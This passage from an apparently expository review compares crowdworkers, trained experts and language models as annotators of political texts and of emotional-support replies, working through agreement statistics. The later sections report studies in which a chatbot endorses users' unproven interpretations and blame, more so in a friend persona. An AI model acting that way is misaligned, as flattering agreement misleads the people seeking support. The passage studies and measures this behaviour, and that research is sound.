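The physicians took about 36 minutes to rate a batch of nine whole answers and 69 minutes when they rated the answers sentence by sentence. To see whether standards had shifted, the researchers had each physician rate six early answers again at the end, but six were too few to tell. Larger studies can record how long annotators spend on each screen and test coders with items whose labels are already known. Respondents' questions have no correct answers, so researchers can only check whether respondents are paying attention, for example by instructing them to choose a particular option.

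An "unsure" option is another simple safeguard. When one labelling experiment offered "don't know" to half of its annotators, fewer than 3% chose it and the overall distribution of labels did not change, which is evidence against some survey researchers' fear that the option invites people to stop thinking. In another project, annotators marked themselves uncertain more often on some genres of text, and the model the researchers tested had trouble with the same genres.

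## Political texts coded by researchers, crowds and models

People, mostly politicians, journalists and diplomats, wrote all the texts in this section. The studies are still relevant to the annotation of model outputs because, in the largest of them, researchers, crowdworkers and models labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. Differences between their labels therefore cannot come from different written instructions.

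### How many crowdworkers equal one expert

In an early comparison of crowd and expert labels, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repeat five labelling tasks that experts had already done. Ten workers labelled each item. In one task, they rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

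Six experts had rated the same headlines. One expert's ratings correlated at 0.58 on average with the mean of the other five, and a single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.42. On average, the combined ratings of four workers did as well as one expert, though the number needed varied from two for anger to nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell just short (0.69 against 0.71). In a task on the meaning of the word "president", nine of ten workers disagreed with an expert label that had wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

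Snow and colleagues found that the average rating of four crowd workers was as good as one expert's rating. An average of four experts' ratings would also be better than one expert's, so the finding is mainly about price. The researchers paid two dollars for 7,000 ratings.

Political scientists had a stronger reason to try crowds, because their main expert coding is unlikely to be repeated. The Manifesto Project, which has coded nearly 4,000 party manifestos since 1945, has one country specialist assign each sentence to one of 56 categories. For *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit, Conway and colleagues took 18,263 sentences from British manifestos of 1987 to 2010 and used a much simpler scheme. Readers decided whether a sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither, then placed economic sentences on a five-point scale from very left to very right and social ones on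 a scale from liberal to conservative. Political science faculty and graduate students received the same instructions as crowdworkers around the world.

Benoit and colleagues combined many judgements into positions for each party and found the crowd's results indistinguishable from the experts'. They also compared the positions with independent surveys of experts. The crowd succeeded partly because the question was simpler. The researchers rejected the 56 categories partly because they thought it impossible to explain such a scheme clearly to a worldwide crowd.

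The result also applies to whole manifestos, where errors on single sentences largely cancel out. Nakamura and colleagues later compared the labels that six of the original coders gave to 100 of the sentences, and the average alpha between pairs of coders was only 0.45. Labels of chatbot replies can have the same limitation. They may be reliable enough for comparing two models' averages over thousands of replies, but too unreliable for deciding whether one reply was dangerous.

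### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Benoit and colleagues attach the usual condition for averaging to their method, which is that workers must not share a systematic bias. Simple arithmetic shows what such a bias costs. Suppose each worker's score is the true value, plus a bias b that all workers share, plus an independent error with variance s². The expected squared error of the average of n workers is then

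b² + s² / n

Adding more workers reduces the error from their independent mistakes but not from a bias they all share. In an invented example, workers scoring manifesto sentences have independent errors with a variance of 4, and they all place formal language half a point too far to the right. Experts have no shared bias and an error variance of 1.

| Number of labels averaged | Squared error, workers | Squared error, experts |
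|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Six crowd workers together have a lower error than one expert, but no number of workers can match the average of four experts, because the workers' error never falls below 0.25.

Majority votes on yes/no labels can go more badly wrong. If each worker has a 60% chance of labelling a text correctly, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time. If a text misleads most readers, so that each worker's chance is only 40%, the majority is right about 25% of the time, less often than a single worker.

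The fear ratings look like a case of shared bias, but the workers were probably just too few. If r is one worker's correlation with the experts and q the correlation between two workers, the average of n workers correlates with the experts at

r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × q))

For fear, the correlation was 0.418 with one worker and 0.689 with ten, which implies a q of about 0.30. With these values, around 15 workers would have matched the expert. Adding more workers would raise the correlation to only about 0.77, partly because of anything the workers had in common and partly because the experts' average is imperfect.

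Benoit and colleagues used a statistical model that detects each worker's habits by comparing that worker with the others. The model gave nearly the same party positions as simple averaging. Such a comparison can't reveal a habit that all the workers share, so researchers need an outside standard to find it.

### From crowdworkers to models

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, used ChatGPT to label four samples of tweets and news articles, totalling 6,183 texts, for relevance, topic, stance and framing. Measured against human reference labels, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers and cost about a thirtieth as much. It also had higher "intercoder agreement" than both the crowdworkers and trained annotators.

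The agreement figure is much weaker evidence than the accuracy figure. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) point out in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that a model's agreement with itself shows only how consistently it labels the same text. Two runs of one model share its biases, whereas two research assistants have at least read the text separately.

Pangakis and Wolken also doubted that the accuracy would hold for other material, since a model may have memorised public datasets during training. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from 11 datasets that were not publicly available. Its median accuracy was 0.85, but in nine of the tasks it either missed more than half of the texts that people had labelled positive or gave more wrong positive labels than right ones.

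They treated the published human labels as correct. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to reproduce those labels, but when GPT-4 and a human label differ, it doesn't establish whether the model or the person was wrong, or whether the codebook allowed both answers.

### Fourteen studies labelled again

Nakamura and colleagues designed their comparison to separate these possibilities. For each of the 14 political science studies, they chose one yes/no concept and drew 100 texts at random from the original collection. The three doctoral students who wrote the paper and 13 models labelled every text. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

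Alpha among the students ranged from 0.87 to −0.02. It was highest for negative campaigning in short messages from a laboratory election, where the students only had to decide whether a candidate attacked the opponent. It was lowest for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, where they agreed no more often than expected by chance. British MPs routinely thank and praise one another, and the students had to decide whether a compliment about a colleague's campaign for her local hospital was an appeal to emotion or just politeness.

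The models agreed more with the students when the students agreed more with one another. The table shows average alphas for the two halves of the sample, excluding Mistral 7B, which did clearly worse.

| Studies | Between students | Between a model and the students |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

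In the lower half, all 12 models agreed with the students more than the students agreed with each other. This does not make the models better readers in every respect, because both students' errors lower their agreement with each other, while only one student's errors lower that student's agreement with a consistent coder. If the students' disagreements were all random errors around one correct reading, a coder who made no errors would correlate with each student at the square root of the students' agreement with each other, about 0.78 in the upper half and 0.53 in the lower. The best models fell below both values, so they too made errors or interpreted some texts differently.

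For the crowd comparison, the researchers recruited 165 people in the United States and gave each the codebook for one study and 20 of its texts. Between 10 and 13 workers labelled each set. On these shared texts, mean alpha was 0.329 between models and students and 0.199 between crowdworkers and students. The difference was 0.129, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.033 to 0.226. Models agreed with the students more than crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 studies. The table shows three of those studies and all three in which crowdworkers agreed more.

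| Concept | Models and students | Crowdworkers and students |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Climate change as a security issue | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Taxes as a cost of climate policy | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Dysfunction of Western democracies | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Financial policy | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Gun control | −0.16 | −0.15 |

The reversal for gun control is effectively a tie, since both sources are below chance level. Only the reversal for Western dysfunction is large, and with 20 texts, a few changed labels can change alpha substantially. The average over 14 studies is more reliable than any single row.

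The crowd's 0.199, however, is an average over individual workers, whereas Snow and Benoit argued for pooling workers' labels. If we treat alpha as a correlation and suppose that two workers' labels correlate at 0.3, the formula for averages gives about 0.33 for ten pooled workers, which would match a single model. On the full samples, pooling the 13 models by majority vote also raised agreement with individual students, by 0.07 on average. For tasks like these, one model is therefore a better choice than one crowdworker. The data do not show that a model beats a well-run crowd, although ten workers cost far more.

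### Texts that divide every kind of reader

Texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models as the chance that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, from the models' 13 labels would differ. This chance is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. In the other studies, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. The same measure rose from 0.27 to 0.37 among crowdworkers.

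In another test, the researchers set one student aside and checked how often each model agreed with that student. In the studies with higher human agreement, the average was 89% when the other two students agreed with each other and 66% when they did not. There were only two possible labels, so when the other two disagreed, the student set aside always formed a majority with one of them. The models therefore matched the majority in 66% of these split cases, moderately better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

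Training in the subject did not resolve disagreement over the contested texts. Five political scientists with doctorates and relevant research experience labelled texts from two of the studies, one on climate change at the United Nations and one on conditions for World Bank loans. The texts were the ten from each study on which models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

| Pair of annotators | Agreement where models agreed | Agreement where models disagreed |
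|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two students | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |
| A model and an expert | 90% | 56% |
| A crowdworker and an expert | 68% | 66% |

Agreement fell by the same amount among experts and students on the contested texts, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain their disagreements. Two crowdworkers agreed in only 60% of cases even on the easy texts, where ambiguity is an unlikely cause. It is more likely that many crowdworkers had not learned the codebook or were not reading closely. Ambiguity may explain which texts crowdworkers disagree on most across the 14 studies, but it does not explain their high disagreement on texts of all kinds.

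On the contested texts, crowdworkers matched the experts more often than the models did. With only 20 texts, this difference could be due to chance. The percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement, so a tendency among both crowdworkers and experts to answer "yes" would be enough to produce the difference.

Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement among models to find the texts that people should review. This is a sensible use of limited expert time, because a contested text is more likely to reveal a gap in the codebook than one picked at random. Disagreement between repeated runs of a single model works less well. When the researchers ran seven open models ten times each, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label on 41% of the texts the students disagreed on and 11% of the others, while Gemma 3-27B hardly ever changed its label on either kind.

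The method also misses errors that all the models share. Pangakis and Wolken warn that a model's errors are likely to be correlated across texts, and models from different companies may have learned the same mistake. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of the texts the models agree on, as well as the disputed ones. Nakamura and colleagues do recommend starting with a random sample.

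Some texts remain ambiguous after review, and the researchers suggest reporting a range for these instead of choosing a label. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as "no" and the upper end counts every one as "yes". They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen climate passages ambiguous, so the share of passages presenting climate change as a security issue would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points before any sampling error. In their reanalysis of which countries use such language, different defensible labels could reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Statistical corrections that treat human labels as the truth gave narrower results, but only because they assume each passage has one right answer.

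### A clearer codebook

A more detailed codebook can reduce disagreement, but it does not help every annotator. The revised codebook raised the students' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64 when they classified memoranda and meeting records from Cold War crises as mainly about an adversary's politics or mainly about military matters. With the new version, several recent models also reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, did worse than before, perhaps because they could not keep track of longer instructions.

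The crowd provides a cleaner test than the students because none of the workers helped develop the new rules. The researchers randomly assigned 10 workers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, and both groups labelled the same 20 texts. Alpha was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one, which is good evidence that the codebook's wording itself made a difference.

Agreement between crowdworkers and students rose much less, from 60% to 66%, and the increase was not statistically significant. The new codebook clearly increased agreement among the workers, but 20 texts are too few to show whether it also brought them closer to the interpretation the researchers intended.

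It is also unclear which change in the codebook helped. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But the two codebooks in their appendix have almost the same definition and rules, and the visible difference is four example passages, two political and two military. Either the examples accounted for most of the improvement, or the appendix prints the improved rules in both codebooks. In a separate experiment, the researchers added and removed parts of the prompts for seven open models across all 14 studies. Explicit classification rules helped most, but they raised agreement with the students by only about three percentage points.

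Vague rules should have the same effect when the texts are chatbot replies. The models' performance may not carry over as easily, because chatbot replies resemble the models' own output, and none of these studies tested models on such text.

### How far the equivalence goes

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" as coders. They mean that a model agrees with a person about as often as another person does, and disagrees on the same texts. This is a fair description of recent models and these three students across the 14 studies, but several features of the design limit how far it generalizes.

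The students were untrained, which lowers the standard the models had to meet. They were also the study's authors and knew what it was meant to test. In three of the studies, they checked their labels against the original human labels and disagreed with those no more than with one another. They are therefore unlikely to have been unusually poor coders, but this check does not replace a comparison with a trained team.

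GPT-5.5 helped to draft the codebooks from the published articles and was also one of the 13 coders. The researchers checked and revised its drafts, but instructions that a model helped to phrase may be easier for models to follow. To address these doubts, the researchers repeated the comparison with detailed codebooks from three other projects. On the manifesto sentences, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had 0.45 among themselves. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, which had 12 categories, the two models reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the students reached 0.46. This is the best evidence that the main result does not depend on the wording of the codebooks. However, the models may have seen some of these published data in training, which would inflate their scores.

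The choice of texts for the crowd probably reduced the models' lead over individual crowdworkers. Half of the 20 texts in each set were chosen because models had disagreed about them, so many models were bound to differ from any given student on those texts. In the two studies that experts also labelled, models matched students in 96% of cases on the easy texts, while crowdworkers matched them in 66%. On the contested texts, models matched students in 58% of cases and crowdworkers in 51%. A random sample would contain fewer contested texts, so the alphas of 0.329 and 0.199 are not estimates of agreement on ordinary material.

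Similar averages are also weaker evidence than a formal test of equivalence, which assumes that two sources differ unless the data show that they are alike. A small p-value in such a test supports equivalence. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applied one to a model's labels on two datasets. The model passed on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, which contains fact-checked political claims (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result leaves open whether the model's labels differed from people's, so equivalence has to be shown separately for each task.

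Even perfect equivalence between models and students would not show that their labels are valid. On emotive rhetoric, a model could match the students by guessing. Close agreement would not establish validity either. The climate codebook, for example, treated threats to a country's survival as doubtful unless the speaker linked them to security institutions. If students and models had all answered "no" when the Maldives said that rising seas threatened its existence, they would have agreed perfectly, but a political scientist could still object that a state had described a threat to its security. Benoit and colleagues could compare their party positions with independent expert surveys, whereas the checks in the 14-study replication compare labels only with other labels and so cannot rule out a mistake that all the annotators share.

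## Empathy and emotional support rated by trained raters and lay people

Researchers can sometimes check a label for emotional support by asking the person who received the message whether it made them feel understood, whereas they rarely have anyone to ask about a label for a political text. Two studies compare trained raters with lay people on supportive messages, which were written by people in the first study and by a language model in the second.

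### Two hundred conversations and 21 questions

Kumar and colleagues, whose 2025 preprint appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026, took 50 conversations from each of four collections. In each conversation, one side describes a personal problem and a person tries to give support. Each collection has its own framework, a set of questions with a rating scale.

| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Crowdworkers |
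|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats about a negative emotion such as guilt or fear | 3, on a 5-point scale | 2 per conversation |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, each with one reply | 3, on a 3-point scale | 1 per conversation, with up to an hour of training |
| Perceived Empathy | A spoken account of a personal situation and one written reply | 9, on a 7-point scale | 2 to 4 per conversation |
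| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about trouble at work, in which a model plays the person in need | 6, on a 5-point scale | 2 to 11 per conversation |

The three experts also co-wrote the paper. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings after only a brief overview of the frameworks. The main analysis used model ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results describe models from 2024 and 2025.

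The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The preprint's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its results section gives 0.33, which matches the median of the 21 values in its main table. The results section gives the crowd's highest value as 0.63, but the table has 0.70.

The first two medians suggest that the model did slightly better than an expert, but they come from different comparisons. Each expert's ratings were set against those of another single expert. The model's and the crowd's were set against the median of all three experts, which contains less individual error. If we treat kappa as a correlation, the formula for averages from the previous section shows what a fourth, equally reliable expert would reach against the average of the other three:

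0.58 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.58)) = 0.68

The model's 0.60 is therefore somewhat below an expert's level. A second table, in the supplement, gives medians for all three models under two prompting styles. These range from 0.40 to 0.57, and Gemini's median is 0.53 with the prompting style used in the main analysis. All six medians are above the crowd's 0.33, so the model scores higher than the crowd whichever table is right.

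The difference in instructions is a more serious problem for the comparison with crowdworkers. The model's prompt included three expert-scored examples and a guide of several pages, with instructions to value open questions and look for validation before advice. One of the guide's worked examples opens with nearly the same words as a Lend an Ear conversation the model had to rate. Most crowdworkers received far less guidance. The study therefore shows that a model with an expert briefing comes closer to experts than crowdworkers without one. Crowdworkers might have done better with the same guide, although Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that people who do small online tasks tend not to read complex guidelines.

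Many studies of automated judges report an F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a rater finds with the share of the rater's positive labels that are correct. Kumar and colleagues show that this score can easily mislead on a rating scale. When one expert and the crowd rated whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 score between them was 16 out of 100 if only exact matches counted. When the researchers split the seven-point scale into "low" and "high", the score averaged 68 and ranged from 45 to 95, depending on the cutoff.

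### Where the communication experts agreed

The experts agreed much more closely on some questions than on others. The table shows the lowest and highest kappa among the three pairs of experts for eight of the 21 questions.

| What the question asks about | Pairs of experts | Model and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the seeker's experiences and feelings | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
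| Giving practical advice or help | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging the seeker to elaborate | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
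| Dismissing the seeker's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Agreement was highest for behaviour that is explicit in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. It was low for communicating an understanding of feelings, where raters must decide how much of a reply counts as understanding. On that item, two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The third expert probably interpreted the item differently, which a more precise definition might have prevented.

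Kumar and colleagues attribute low agreement to questions about things a transcript cannot show, such as a speaker's intentions or a listener's feelings, but that explanation doesn't fit the Perceived Empathy framework. Six of its nine questions are about how the reply would make the other person feel, and the experts' median kappas on them were between 0.55 and 0.65. However, for eight of the nine questions, answers to the other questions explained more than 90% of the variance. The experts seem to have formed one overall impression of each reply and recorded it several times, so they may have agreed on whether a reply was good without distinguishing "validated" from "affirmed".

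The model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between the model's agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is."

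The question about dismissed emotions is an exception. The experts agreed moderately well on it, but the model's kappa was only 0.17 in the main analysis, and no model exceeded 0.14 in the supplement with either prompt. Dismissive replies may have been too rare for a stable estimate. Even so, these results do not support using an automated judge to detect when a chatbot dismisses a user's distress.

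Crowdworkers came closer to the experts than the model did on three questions, including the one about warmth. They did best on the EPITOME framework, for which they had up to an hour of training. Their kappa with the experts averaged 0.53 over three questions, almost the same as the experts' 0.55 among themselves. These averages suggest that training may close much of the gap between crowdworkers and experts, although Kumar and colleagues say it does not close the gap and point to the question about exploring feelings, where the crowdworkers were clearly worse. Something other than training may also explain the better result, since the EPITOME conversations are short and the scale has only three points.

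### Higher scores from the crowd

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and the model's ratings usually fell in between. One EPITOME conversation shows how the same words can get different scores. A person posted on Reddit about being alone, and the reply acknowledges that this is difficult, mentions that the writer reconnected with an old friend, and asks, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?"

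All three experts scored the question as a weak attempt to explore the poster's feelings because they found it superficial and thought it left the work of support to the poster and the people around them. The crowdworker gave it the highest score. The experts also rated the remark about being alone as only a weak sign of understanding, because it restates what the poster had said. The crowdworker again chose the highest score, but cited the sentence about the old friend as evidence. That sentence does not meet the definition of understanding because it is about the writer's life, not the poster's feelings, although a lonely reader might still take it to mean that the writer has been through something similar.

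In the second example, from a Lend an Ear chat, the supporter answered a complaint by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's bad experience as something that happens to everybody. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed. The other three each read the remark differently, as accepting the person's feelings, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

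Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay people reward the good intention behind a message, while experts score its wording. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts differed in this way. Some conversations had many more crowdworkers than experts, which made a stray rating more likely, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

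Generous ratings lower kappa even if two groups rank the replies in the same order. With squared weights, the coefficient can be written as

κ = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. The crowd's 0.33 therefore reflects both a different ranking of the replies and higher scores overall. The higher scores cancel out when the same crowd compares two chatbots, but they matter when a developer wants to know whether a chatbot's replies are good enough, since an untrained crowd may pass replies that a communication expert would fail.

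Crowd scores also did worse in a comparison that used essays written by people rather than model outputs. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), three co-authors with doctorates saw two empathy scores for each of 20 essays, one from a model and one from crowdworkers, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the model's score for 18 essays (90%), and 46 of the 60 individual votes (77%) went to the model. The researchers had picked the essays on which the two scores differed most, where careless crowd ratings are especially likely, so the result is weak evidence about typical essays.

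### What the support-seekers reported

Unlike most annotation studies, the Perceived Empathy collection includes outside evidence for checking its ratings. For six of its nine questions, the people who had shared their situations also reported how the replies made them feel. The median weighted kappa for agreement with these reports was 0.33 for the crowd's ratings and 0.11 for the experts'.

This is a poor result for the experts because their task on these six questions was to predict exactly this reaction. They agreed fairly well about how much a reply would make the person feel understood, but their ratings had almost no relation to what that person reported, so their agreement was not good evidence that the ratings were valid.

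Kumar and colleagues offer a less damaging explanation. The support-seekers mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale, perhaps out of politeness, and the crowd was generous too, so the two groups' scores might be similar even if they judged the replies differently. But generosity alone can't explain the agreement, because r, and therefore kappa, would be zero if the crowd's scores were unrelated to the support-seekers'. A kappa of 0.33 means that the crowd picked up something about which replies the support-seekers liked.

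Strict scoring could still explain much of the experts' low kappa. Suppose the crowd's and the experts' scores both had a correlation of 0.33 with the support-seekers' scores, and all three groups' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5. The crowd's kappa would be 0.33 if its average equalled the support-seekers', and the experts' would be 0.11 if their average were three points lower. Three points is a large gap on a seven-point scale, but it is possible when support-seekers rarely chose less than 5. The correlations would show whether the experts misjudged which replies the support-seekers liked or only how much they liked them.

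Neither group predicted the support-seekers' reports well, and polite or uniform reports would be hard for anyone to predict. Kumar and colleagues don't say how closely the model agreed with the support-seekers. Its kappa with the experts on these six questions was between 0.45 and 0.63, so it may well have made the same errors they did.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Groh warns of "over-validation", in which a model avoids hard truths or treats the user's feelings as facts (*What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Northwestern University, 2026). None of the 21 questions would detect this. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that distinguishes comforting users from agreeing with them.

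They took 2,991 posts from Reddit communities where people vent or ask for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post once without a persona, once as the writer's close friend and once as a licensed therapist. A clinical psychologist on the team helped define nine behaviours, which a factor analysis sorted into three groups. The last column illustrates them with the invented user whose sister missed their mother's birthday dinner.

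| Group | Behaviours | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating emotions, calming the user, affirming the user's worth | "It makes sense that you feel hurt." |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining psychology, disputing the user's blame | "She may have been dreading the evening." |
| Endorse | Agreeing with an unproven interpretation, agreeing with the user's blame, intensifying the emotion | "She clearly doesn't care about your mother." |

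Raters first decide whether each behaviour is present in the reply, then score its severity from 1 to 4, or 0 if it is absent. Agreement with an unproven interpretation counts as present if the reply states someone's motives, or how things will turn out, as fact. A hedged agreement scores 2, "They clearly don't respect you" scores 3, and a claim that the others don't care and never will scores 4.

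This two-step design lets researchers report how many replies contain a behaviour, which is easier to understand than an average severity rating. It also lets them distinguish raters who overlook a behaviour from those who notice it but consider it mild.

However, the two steps are not fully consistent. Severity 1 for this behaviour is headed "No endorsement" and describes a reply that repeats the user's interpretation but attributes it to the user. Such a reply should score 0 under the first question because it contains no endorsement, but a rater can choose severity 1 only after answering yes to that question. Two raters who read the reply in the same way could therefore give opposite answers to the first question. The scales for several other behaviours have the same flaw, which could lower agreement on whether a behaviour is present.

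Two automated judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, both scored 8,930 of the replies. Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80% of replies, and the endorsing behaviours in 19% to 40%. GPT-5.6 soothed users more with a friend or therapist persona than with no persona. It endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, and did the reverse as a therapist. Friend replies agreed with an unproven interpretation 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies, and with the user's moral judgement 7 points more often.

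To check the judges, two raters from a university's professional counselling programme independently coded 60 replies without knowing the persona or the judges' scores. The weighted kappa between the raters was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). On endorsement, the two judges' agreement with the raters' average was 0.63 and 0.65.

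Chi and colleagues warn that this does not mean the judges outperformed the trained raters, because the judges were compared with the raters' average and the raters only with each other. A third, equally reliable rater compared with that average would be expected to reach about 0.48. The judges did better than that, but the interval around 0.40 is wide, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had also used Qwen's scores to select replies with both low and high endorsement, and clear contrasts make agreement easier. The trained raters' scores are reliable enough for comparing large sets of replies, but a kappa of 0.40 makes them an unreliable standard for judging a single reply.

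### Whether lay people overlook endorsement

For the lay comparison, Chi and colleagues recruited 94 adults in the United States through Prolific. Each read one post and its three replies, so about three people rated each of 90 replies. Participants coded the replies using a simplified version of the scheme and also gave their own ratings of how helpful and desirable each reply was.

The 60 replies that both trained raters had coded served as the reference. A behaviour counted as confirmed in a reply if both had marked it present, and as absent if both had marked it absent. The table shows how often the majority of the lay raters agreed.

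| Group | Confirmed instances caught | Absent cases recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 73.5% |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 73% |

Lay majorities caught 18 of 30 confirmed instances of endorsement (60%), and Chi and colleagues conclude that lay evaluation has a blind spot there. The 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%, so it includes the 67% for reframing, which is a difference of only two instances in 30. Each instance combines one reply with one of three behaviours, so the same reply, or even the same sentence, can count more than once. Related instances give less information than independent ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

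The last column of the table shows that lay people distinguished present from absent behaviour about equally well in all three groups. They readily reported soothing, even where the trained raters saw none, but were more hesitant to report endorsement. A cautious rater misses more instances but also gives fewer false alarms. The low figure for endorsement may therefore reflect a stricter standard for saying yes rather than a particular inability to recognise it.

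The comparison also favoured the trained raters. An instance counted only if both had marked it, so each of them caught all 30 by definition. Given their kappa of 0.40 on endorsement, a third trained rater would probably have missed some too. On the full scores, the lay average had a weighted kappa of 0.41 with the average of the trained raters, close to the 0.40 between the two trained raters. A fairer benchmark is the 0.48 expected between a third trained rater and that average, and the lay average falls only slightly short of it.

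Individual lay people, by contrast, were very unreliable. Their ICC for endorsement was 0.08, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.21, rising to 0.47 with ten raters and 0.72 with thirty. A larger crowd would therefore detect much more endorsement, unless most people read "She clearly doesn't care about your mother" as kindness, which three raters per reply are too few to determine.

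The data do support the narrower warning that three lay people per reply will miss a good part of the endorsement that two counselling-trained raters agree on. If such a panel finds no endorsement, a developer should not treat that as evidence that a chatbot doesn't endorse users' assumptions.

### Equal helpfulness ratings

Lay people rated the helpfulness of replies on a scale from 0 to 4, giving those in the friend style an average of 2.87 and those in the therapist style 2.78. The researchers had preregistered that they would treat a difference of less than half a point as equivalence. The estimated difference was 0.10, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the two styles met this criterion. Participants noticed the styles to some extent, since they identified the persona in 48% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

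Chi and colleagues infer that differences in endorsement do not show up in overall ratings. The equivalence test is convincing evidence that people rated the two personas similarly, but weak evidence about how people react to endorsement. In the full set of replies, the personas differed by 13 percentage points in how often they showed the most affected behaviour. If lay people rated every reply with that behaviour one point lower, the friend persona's average would fall only about 0.13 points further than the therapist persona's, well within the test's half-point margin. The difference may have been larger among the 90 replies that people rated, but even a 40-point difference would have changed the gap between the averages by only 0.4 points.

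A direct test would compare helpfulness ratings for endorsing and non-endorsing replies to the same post. Equal ratings would show that lay people don't object to endorsement, but they could be right not to. Chi and colleagues note that moral agreement can help someone who really has been treated unfairly. Their scheme records whether a reply endorses the user's view, but a clinician or researcher would still have to judge whether the endorsement was appropriate.

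### Behaviour and reception

The two studies suggest that differences between experts and lay people depend on the task as well as on training. Trained coders use a written definition to judge whether a reply contains a behaviour, while lay people who rate its helpfulness judge how it comes across to a reader. The communication experts judged questions and advice consistently but were poor at predicting how a reply would be received. Chi's lay raters could report what they found helpful but applied definitions inconsistently.

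*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of training from that of the task more clearly, because lay people and professionals gave their personal reactions to the same texts. The texts were answers to 90 questions posted on a counselling website, with one answer from a therapist and one from a model for each question. The 150 Prolific users and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers on statements such as "Overall, I like this answer", without being told that a model had written some of them. Both groups preferred the models' answers. Clinical training therefore doesn't ensure that therapists judge answers differently from lay people when they respond as readers. The therapists might have been stricter with a codebook that directed them to unproven claims about absent people, but the study did not test this.

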